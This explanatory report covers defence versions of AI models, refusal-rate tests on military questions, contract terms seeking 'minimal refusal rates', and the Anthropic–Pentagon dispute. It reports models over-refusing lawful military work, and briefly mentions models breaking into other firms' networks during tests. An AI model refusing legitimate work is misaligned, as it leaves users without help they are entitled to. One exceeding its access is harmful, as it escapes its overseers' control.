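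## Building versions for defence and intelligence agencies

A large military can have a version with fewer refusals built for it, while small defenders struggle to get one at all. A company's "government version" may be its ordinary model on a secure network, the same model under a looser usage policy, or a model trained to behave differently. The product name rarely shows which one an agency has bought, so anyone judging the deal has to work it out from announcements, contracts and press reports.

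### Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in government

Moving an ordinary model to a secure network takes a lot of work but need not change its refusals. Preparing ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the Pentagon, took from February to August 2026. Staff use it through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, on documents that are unclassified but still need protection. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called this kind of preparation "arduous". The builders have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, and compile the data the model will use. One Pentagon agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

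OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls the product a "custom version" and says it has safeguards in the model and the platform and supports "all lawful uses". Two days later, Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails. Both accounts can be right if "custom" refers to the environment and not to the model. Then the contract lets an officer use ChatGPT for anything lawful, but the model may still decline. OpenAI could have changed the model in the six months between Albergotti's article and the launch, but the differences that Nextgov/FCW describes all concern security.

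OpenAI launched the older ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud. It looks like a clearer case of the ordinary model in a secure setting.

Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Based on public material, 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* describes it as a custom chat interface for sensitive but unclassified data. But according to Albergotti, Google and xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses term and "even removed some model-level restrictions". He did not say whether these were filters or trained refusals, and the companies did not immediately respond to his questions. xAI's Grok for Government was added to the portal on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists features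 such as several reasoning modes and reusable workflows, which don't indicate how often Grok refuses requests.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three products on the portal have reached Impact Level 5. This is the Pentagon's highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. It certifies how well the system protects data, so it doesn't show how the model behaves.

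Anthropic's Claude Gov, announced in June 2025 for US national security customers, is the clearest example of a model that behaves differently. Anthropic says that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", but doesn't explain why the change was needed. One possible reason is that an ordinary model might treat a page stamped "secret" as a leak and wrongly decline to summarise it for a reader with clearance. The claim about refusals covers only classified material, so it doesn't show that Claude Gov would help to design a weapon. Anthropic also claims that the models are better at handling intelligence documents, critical languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that Claude Gov can run in top-secret environments.

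Once a model's weights are public, other organisations can build government versions of it, and the original developer has little say over which armies retrain it. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's openly released Llama that the American start-up Scale AI trained to answer defence questions. Chinese developers adapted another Llama model into ChatBIT, for open-source intelligence and military communication.

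| Product | Documented setting | What seems to differ from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | An agency's own cloud | The network |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, unclassified work | The network and the permitted uses; reportedly not the guardrails (Albergotti) |
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, unclassified work | The network and the permitted uses; reportedly some restrictions on the model (Albergotti) |
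| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, unclassified work | The same as for Gemini |
| Claude Gov | Classified networks | The model itself, which refuses less with classified material (Anthropic) |

### How the usage policies changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules would have prevented it from selling most of this. Its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported that the company had removed the second phrase. The Decoder compared the old and new policies and showed that the version of 10 January no longer mentioned the military, but still prohibited using the service to harm people and gave weapons development as an example.

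An OpenAI spokesperson said the edit was part of a rewrite for clarity, and would not comment on whether the ban on harming others generally ruled out military use. The company later told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That explains why a blanket ban was too broad, but a narrow exception for defensive work would also have solved the problem.

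In 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage restrictions as it made two Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Its examples of permitted foreign intelligence analysis included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. By March 2026, Anthropic had added domestic surveillance to its list of uses that remain forbidden.

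In February 2025, Google dropped a promise it had made in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company replaced it with a commitment to human oversight, due diligence and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". According to Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, justified the change by writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This argument supports helping some governments, but the 2018 promise had ruled out weapons work for any customer.

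An exception is easier to audit than a general rewrite of the rules, because it identifies the customer and the purpose, and whoever grants it can be asked why. When a company deletes a ban, it has to judge each case by the remaining rules, and phrases such as "harm others" give little guidance on what an army may do. It can still be hard for outsiders to tell which models an exception covers. Anthropic's exceptions don't extend to models above AI Safety Level 2, but its Claude Gov announcement doesn't give those models' level, so outsiders can't tell whether the exceptions apply to them.

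### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages about the contracts through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes duties for the companies that go well beyond supplying software.

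The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its strategy for advanced AI and to brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, they could receive test datasets built from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for future use of AI. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and to lead seminars on responsible deployment.

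All four companies agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. They also agreed to predict how their own future models might cause trouble, which was called "risk forecasting". The stated aim was the "iterative refinement" of models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. By February 2026, a contract amendment provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units.

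A developer that sees only public traffic can't know which military requests its model wrongly declines, because it has few examples and nobody to say which were legitimate. Under these terms, the customer provides examples and guidance through test datasets and mission briefings. The developer then depends on the customer's view of what is legitimate, since the people who write the test questions also want them answered.

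The contracts' aims range from logistics to "warfighting", which is broader than the foreign intelligence analysis allowed by Anthropic's published exceptions. The documents are heavily redacted, and the Pentagon blacked out the descriptions of products it added later. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether a company's military work matches its public policy.

### How often public models refuse military questions

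The argument for a military version that refuses less is that soldiers do violent work lawfully and need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, ChatGPT declined (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A targeting officer would not want that refusal, though most people would want it in a public product.

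To measure the problem, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 questions without AI help. The lead author of the questions had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common, and likely to be refused. Software searched each model's answer for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model then sorted the flagged answers into refusals, deflections that avoided the question, and honest admissions of ignorance. The researchers counted blank responses separately, because these presumably came from filters around the model. These are the percentages for some of the 31 public models and for one military model:

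| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, gpt-oss-20b tuned for military tasks | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
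| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No public model answered more than two-thirds of the questions. Refusal rates varied widely between suppliers and also depended on settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions without step-by-step reasoning and 83.3% with it, so an agency could get more answers from changing a setting than from a looser contract.

The blank responses help distinguish filtering from refusals by the model itself. Removing the filters from Claude 4.5 Sonnet could have unblocked answers to at most 12.8% of the questions; the model itself refused or deflected another 40.0%. GPT 5.2 returned no blanks, so its refusals probably came from training.

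Training a model for military tasks doesn't by itself make it refuse less. EdgeRunner 20B's developers tuned it for such tasks, but it refused almost exactly as often as the model they started from.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that models would probably refuse. If an office sends 10,000 requests a day and 1% resemble the veterans' questions, a model that refuses 95.2% of those will refuse about 95 requests a day. If 30% resemble them, it will refuse 2,856. The users that OpenAI and the Pentagon have in mind for ChatGPT Mil, who draft transport requests and reconcile supply records, are probably much closer to the 1% case. An intelligence unit that studies insurgents may be closer to the 30% case.

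FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which offers the military an AI assistant as an alternative to tools built on well-known general models (Defense One, *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, 2026). High refusal rates in general models help sell such a product. The company keeps the 221 questions private for security reasons, though US military staff and civil servants can ask to audit its data and methods. A judge that is given only flagged answers could also miss evasions that contain none of the listed phrases, which would make the models look more helpful than they were.

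Models refused less often when the researchers tested them on 1,500 AI-written variations of the veterans' questions. GPT 5.2 refused 80.5% of the variations and Claude 4.5 Opus 29.3%. The ranking of models stayed much the same, so the test may be more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute refusal rates.

A different kind of test produced almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 21 models. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. But the researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence, so that keywords would not trigger filters. The models also only had to choose answers about military rules, which is easier than helping to plan combat.

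The few refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when a soldier may fire or how to treat a detainee. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger them. Similarly, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused cyber defenders' requests 2.72 times as often when they contained security-sensitive words as when equivalent requests were worded neutrally.

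Neither military test used a random sample of soldiers' requests. The Pentagon could draw one from GenAI.mil and have reviewers from outside the requesting units decide which refusals were false. Until someone does this, the evidence supports relaxing refusals for specific jobs where they happen constantly, but not relaxing them by default for three million people.

### Reliability and targeting

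A user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong answer. The best models in the test by Johns and colleagues scored 95.4% on average. At that accuracy, a relaxed version that answered 1,000 questions its predecessor had refused would get about 46 wrong. The models did worse on some subjects, including moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Free-form questions about a real operation may well be harder than the test's three-option questions, so the true error rate could be higher.

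According to Albergotti, Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use models in situations where the models are unreliable or could endanger lives. He adds that the military might rely too much on a model during an operation and hit the wrong target. Reducing refusals doesn't cause such errors, but it removes one point where the system would have stopped.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates" probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Khlaaf also objects to private companies making decisions in war that states have a duty to make, whether by recommending targets or by choosing a military's guardrails.

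The two objections are compatible if someone other than the company or the military unit sets and tests the limits. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since a company that removes its guardrails makes fewer decisions for the state. Khlaaf argues for something close to this independent role when she criticises the risk forecasting in the 2025 contracts. She says companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during tests are fit to design guardrails for an army.

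OpenAI replies that its tools support legitimate work and refuse uses that cross its published limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. These replies are reasonable for an office tool but weaker for classified networks, where OpenAI's models may support intelligence and planning. A preference that officials express in a background briefing also doesn't bind their successors.

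Albergotti makes a broader defence, arguing that AI is a tool, not a weapon, and could save lives on the battlefield by taking people out of danger. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models never to refuse a legitimate request. Even so, they favour removing only the behaviours that stop soldiers from doing their jobs, and keeping other protections, such as those against disclosing personal data. Neither position addresses the worry about errors. Making models more obedient would not reduce errors, though better testing might.

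A supplier may not learn what its model contributed to a military operation. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when asked whether the models had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, said he did not know. If the supplier can't find out, it can't learn from any mistake or correct the model, and the military has to do both.

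### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Its announcement gives no results and mentions no system card, so it is unclear how much less the models refuse, whether the change affected subjects other than classified material, and how the models scored on those tests. A model can go through the same tests as another and do worse on some of them. The announcements of ChatGPT Mil don't include a refusal rate either.

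Some secrecy is justified, since a list of the questions that a military model answers could reveal what the military is working on. But a refusal rate on a public test reveals little. Johns and colleagues built their questions from official doctrine, and a supplier could run the same questions on its public and government models and publish both scores. EdgeRunner AI has already published refusal rates for its own military models, including an unfavourable 96.7%.

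## How government buyers use contracts to reduce refusals

Government buyers can try to set how often a model refuses through the contract, rather than leaving the decision to the supplier. In 2026, US agencies drafted three kinds of contract term to do this. A licence for any lawful use lets the agency use the model for anything the law allows. A ban on policy-based refusals bars the system from declining a request merely because the vendor's own rules exclude it. A behaviour specification describes how the delivered model must act, such as by rarely refusing.

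Suppose an army planner gives a model a list of bridges that carry enemy supplies and asks which to destroy first. The attack would be lawful. But the vendor's usage policy forbids help with targeting, a filter blocks requests about it, and the vendor has also trained the model to decline them. Each term, used alone, would remove a different obstacle:

| Contract term | May the planner ask? | Does the filter still block the request? | Does the model itself still decline? |
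|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for any lawful use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on policy-based refusals | Only if the contract also permits the use | No | Yes, unless the ban extends to training |
| Behaviour specification | Only if the contract also permits the use | Yes, unless the specification covers filters too | No, or only rarely |

Some of these terms are also easier for a buyer to enforce than others. Lawyers can check a licence by reading the contract, and testers can check a specification by asking the model questions. A ban on policy-based refusals is harder to enforce because it depends on why the model refused. A user may see the same short apology whatever the reason, and often only the vendor can trace which safeguard produced it.

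### The Pentagon's order of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) committed to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It is unclear whether the department issued a standard clause.

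The order plainly calls for a licence. It may also call for a ban on policy-based refusals, depending on what counts as a usage policy constraint, which Hegseth did not define. A filter that enforces the policy could count. A refusal that the vendor trained into the model fits the term less easily, because the model would still refuse if the vendor withdrew its policy.

The same paragraph of the strategy deals with trained behaviour, but for a different reason. Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and asked for objectivity benchmarks within 90 days, to be used as a main criterion for buying models. A model that declines politically sensitive questions could score badly on such a benchmark, but the benchmark would not test whether a model answers the planner's question about bridges.

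Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to build and test a version that refuses less. ChatGPT Mil took six months to prepare, even though no change to its refusals was reported. An agency that follows the timetable will usually get the public model with a broader licence. Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as their makers and users intend.

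### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

One contract document goes further and specifies how often the models should refuse. The Intercept obtained the document, labelled version P00003, through its lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts. The document expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. OpenAI's deliverables include the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The definition of Mission Models covers OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

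The visible text gives no number, test or list of subjects. "Minimal" might mean close to zero, or as low as the remaining safeguards allow, so neither side could easily prove a breach. The definition also doesn't separate false refusals from correct ones, so under a literal reading, a model that helped with an unlawful order would meet it better than one that declined. However, the Pentagon blacked out much of the document, and the hidden parts may contain limits.

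A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company accepted the contents of P00003, including this wording, that day. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only executed contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that P00003 was the signed and executed version.

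Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but was unsure what it was or why his department had released it. He promised a full account but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that P00003 "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

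OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in force, but OpenAI's denial is broader. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to it. He said the department proposed the language in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement, unlike Evans's, would be true even if the parties had signed the wording on 6 February and replaced it later that month.

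The parties signed another version on 27 February for work on classified networks. It has the same heading about refining Mission Models, but the Pentagon redacted everything beneath it, and neither side has published the clause. Readers therefore can't tell whether the contract still defines Mission Models, whether other wording serves the same purpose, or what OpenAI has to refine. The evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI agreed to one, because OpenAI's own denial attributes the wording to the department.

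### The civilian purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys products and services for civilian agencies. In August 2025 it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing schedule, which state and local governments can also use, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In March 2026 the GSA proposed contract terms for AI products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes, as background to the proposal, the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes".

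GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in its draft of 6 March, would give the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This ban would not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

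For example, a benefits investigator might ask a model to explain how a set of phishing tools works. The vendor would have had to lift a filter that blocked the request under its own policy, but could have left in place a refusal that came from training. This carve-out spared vendors an expensive duty, but it also created a loophole, because a vendor determined to keep a limit could train it into the next model, where the ban wouldn't apply. That would be worse for nearly everyone, since the limit would then affect every user of that model.

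GSA did not define "discretionary" either. A vendor might have argued that refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent follows from its legal duties, while an agency with a lawful defensive purpose might have called the same refusal discretionary.

Other parts of the draft would have strengthened the ban. The clause would have overridden the vendor's own terms. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) points out that these included terms of sale the government had already accepted. The company that signed the contract would have been responsible for the model's developer, so a reseller would have been liable for refusals it could not change. "Eyes off" rules would also have limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. A vendor could therefore have had to switch off a filter while losing most of its ability to see how the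 customer used the model.

Under the March draft, the government would own any model fine-tuned specifically for it, and the vendor would have to delete its copies when the contract ended unless told otherwise. Vendors also couldn't use government data to improve their other models. That would protect confidential work, but it would also prevent vendors from using an agency's examples of false refusals to correct the public version.

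The ban applied by default, but an agency and a vendor could agree to change the licence and refusal terms for a single order. This would have helped large vendors with bargaining power more than small ones.

Industry objected to the draft, and GSA extended the comment period and published a new version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the refusal ban had gone. Several neighbouring terms survived or changed:

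| Subject | March draft | June redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Policy-based refusals | Banned, with no duty to retrain | No ban |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes for a single order | By agreement between agency and vendor | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |
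| "Unbiased AI principles" | The vendor makes "commercial efforts" to comply | The vendor must "ensure" compliance |
| Human access to government data | Restricted | Restricted |

The new licence also covers only the commercially available features needed for the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency would struggle to use the licence to demand a version that refuses less, because the public model's refusals are part of what the vendor sells. The agency might still get round a usage policy by writing the forbidden task into the scope of work, since the clause takes precedence over the vendor's terms. But the vendor would see the task before signing and could decline the order. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence.

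The stricter neutrality duty could have brought refusals back into the contract indirectly. It derives from a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The June redraft covered bias introduced through training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, so here GSA's terms did cover the model's trained behaviour. A model that answered questions about one party's policies but declined the same questions about another's would be an obvious problem. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record cases in which models declined government queries, partly as evidence of technical constraints beyond the contractor's control.

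GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes a much weaker duty on vendors, who need only use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause still overrides commercial agreements. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* lists the main changes and doesn't mention the refusal ban returning. It reports that the government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. An agency that objects to refusals can therefore stop using the model without proving a fault, but it can't order the vendor to make the model comply.

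GSA adopted the final clause as a departure from its regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. It plans another round of public comment before it writes a permanent rule, so the dropped terms could come back.

The Pentagon issued guidance on the bias order in October. Vendors may have to hand over their acceptable use policies, and buyers may ask about training, content moderation and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A vendor gets 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the order's principles. Asking about training, moderation and safeguards before signing a contract could help any buyer worried about refusals find out which safeguard is responsible.

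### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House took a harder line on national security while GSA was softening its position on civilian purchases. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, twelve days before GSA published its redraft. The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role.

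Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The instruction mainly targets vendors' ability to switch systems off, but its wording could also cover refusals. A new filter that blocks work the model used to do might count as a material modification, and so might a new version trained to refuse more. Trump did not set a refusal rate or require a standard licence.

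The instruction is hard to carry out with a hosted model because it concerns what a company is able to do, and a vendor that runs the computers can switch the model off. A contract can make switching it off a breach, but the vendor would lose the ability only if the model moved to computers the government controls. It is unclear how the Pentagon reconciles the instruction with its cloud-only agreement with OpenAI.

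Requiring approval for changes could also delay urgent fixes. If a vendor discovers that a prompt defeats its filters, it needs to change the filters within hours. Agencies could avoid this delay by approving emergency security updates in advance and reviewing them afterwards.

Trump also asked for "steerable" systems, defining steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. This comes closest to a behaviour specification. He did not say who should do the steering. If agencies are to do it themselves, they will need the right to fine-tune models, which would also let them train refusals away. The memorandum allows agencies to customise commercial models internally or build their own.

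Trump ordered agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policies. The order also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct. A model that declines 1% of an agency's 10,000 daily requests produces 100 refusals a day, but it would be odd to call those a pattern of conduct by the company. A company that declines several times to change its usage policy fits the term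 better. A company that trains refusals into its model and won't offer an alternative falls between these two cases.

The same list of policies forbids agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. But the memorandum creates no rights that anyone, including a vendor that refuses such work, can enforce against the government in court. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

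### Where the buyer's leverage comes from

The sums in the prototype contracts are too small to explain why a large developer would give way. A contract worth up to $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $500 million, which might not survive turning the contract down.

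Losing the government as a customer can cost a large company much more than the contract. Trump's termination order also covers Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, and contractors that use its model may have to drop it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who dealt with Anthropic, explained why the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. He said he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model whose outputs he couldn't trust, according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*.

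Buyers also gain power when they can replace a supplier quickly, because an agency that can switch to a less restrained model may not need to negotiate over refusals. Hegseth ordered program managers to buy AI in modular systems that outside firms can connect to without the main contractor's help. Trump told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors.

The buyer needs only one willing vendor. If four companies each had a 30% chance of accepting a contract term, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice, once one company accepts, the others risk losing the work, so their own chances of accepting probably rise. A company that wants to keep a limit therefore has a strong interest in its rivals keeping it too.

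Vendors also have some leverage. Few companies build the most advanced models, and Hegseth's 30-day target makes the Pentagon dependent on them. The one-year exceptions in Trump's memorandum suggest the White House expects agencies to need some companies they would otherwise drop. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it got the "minimal refusal rates" wording removed just by objecting.

Once one military supplier accepts a term, the government can put it in standard contracts for companies that never had a chance to negotiate it. The GSA draft would have done this for civilian purchases, and Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Pentagon was considering similar terms for future contracts. The civilian attempt failed, at least for now. GSA had to show its draft to the industry and received more than 75 comments on the June version, whereas the Pentagon negotiated its classified work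 in private. Public drafting seems to have let vendors object together, so that none had to risk a contract by objecting alone.

### Elected governments, vendors and the limits on use

The buyer's argument is based on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose the executives who write a vendor's usage policy. The White House presents its memorandum as protecting the constitutional chain of command. A vendor also lacks the secret information that may show a request is lawful and urgent. If an army buys from four companies, its soldiers could face four sets of rules for the same task.

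Michael also argued for reliability, saying he wanted a partner who is "not going to wig out in the middle" of an operation. A commander who has planned around a model can't easily replace it if it declines a request or the vendor withdraws it. This concern applies even to someone who trusts the vendor's judgement more than the government's, because an unexpected refusal at the wrong moment can endanger people nobody meant to put at risk.

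These arguments support the licence better than they support the other terms. They give a reason for the state to decide what its officials may do, but they don't show that a company must sell to the state or that a model with fewer refusals will work safely. Limiting the model to "lawful" uses also constrains an agency less than it seems to when the agency itself makes the first judgement of legality and keeps the use secret. A legislature could set firmer limits by statute, which would answer the complaint about unelected executives and still constrain the agency.

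Vendors can reply that a safeguard isn't always a separate part they can remove. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, kept refusing attack requests after OpenAI removed its filters. Retraining can reduce such refusals, but it may also weaken others that the customer never mentioned. GSA conceded part of the point when it exempted retraining from its ban. Resellers have even less control. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that under the final clause, contractors may be responsible for meeting requirements even when they don't control the underlying model.

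A vendor's claim that it can't remove a refusal is a strong reply to a demand for immediate change but a weaker one to a demand for a new product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built versions that refuse less, such as Claude Gov and GPT-5.6-Cyber. The vendor may mean that removing the refusal would take months, cost a lot or need fresh testing, and a buyer should ask which of these applies.

A better behaviour specification would name the subjects and set two measurable thresholds. For example, the model might have to answer at least 95% of 200 lawful requests drawn from the agency's real work and refuse at least 95% of 200 unlawful or forbidden ones. A model that refused nothing would fail the second test, even though it would satisfy a contract that asked only for minimal refusals. Independent reviewers would have to sort the requests into the two sets.

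If a model wrongly refused 10 of the 200 lawful requests, its measured rate would be 5%, but with so small a sample its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The parties should agree on the sample size and the margin in advance, and repeat both tests whenever the vendor updates the model or its filters.

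## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use limits

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose unless the contract made two exceptions. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from military work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal, and the lawsuits have made public many details of the negotiations that would usually stay private.

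### The break of February 2026

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's public list of exceptions doesn't mention offensive cyber operations, so someone who had read only that list would not have known that the military's terms allowed them. Throughout this period, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

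In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept these two. The September date comes from a court filing by Anthropic, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons argument would weaken as models improved, but the surveillance argument would apply until the law changed.

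Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would still apply if government lawyers judged a use lawful, but Hegseth's January strategy ruled out such terms.

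Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

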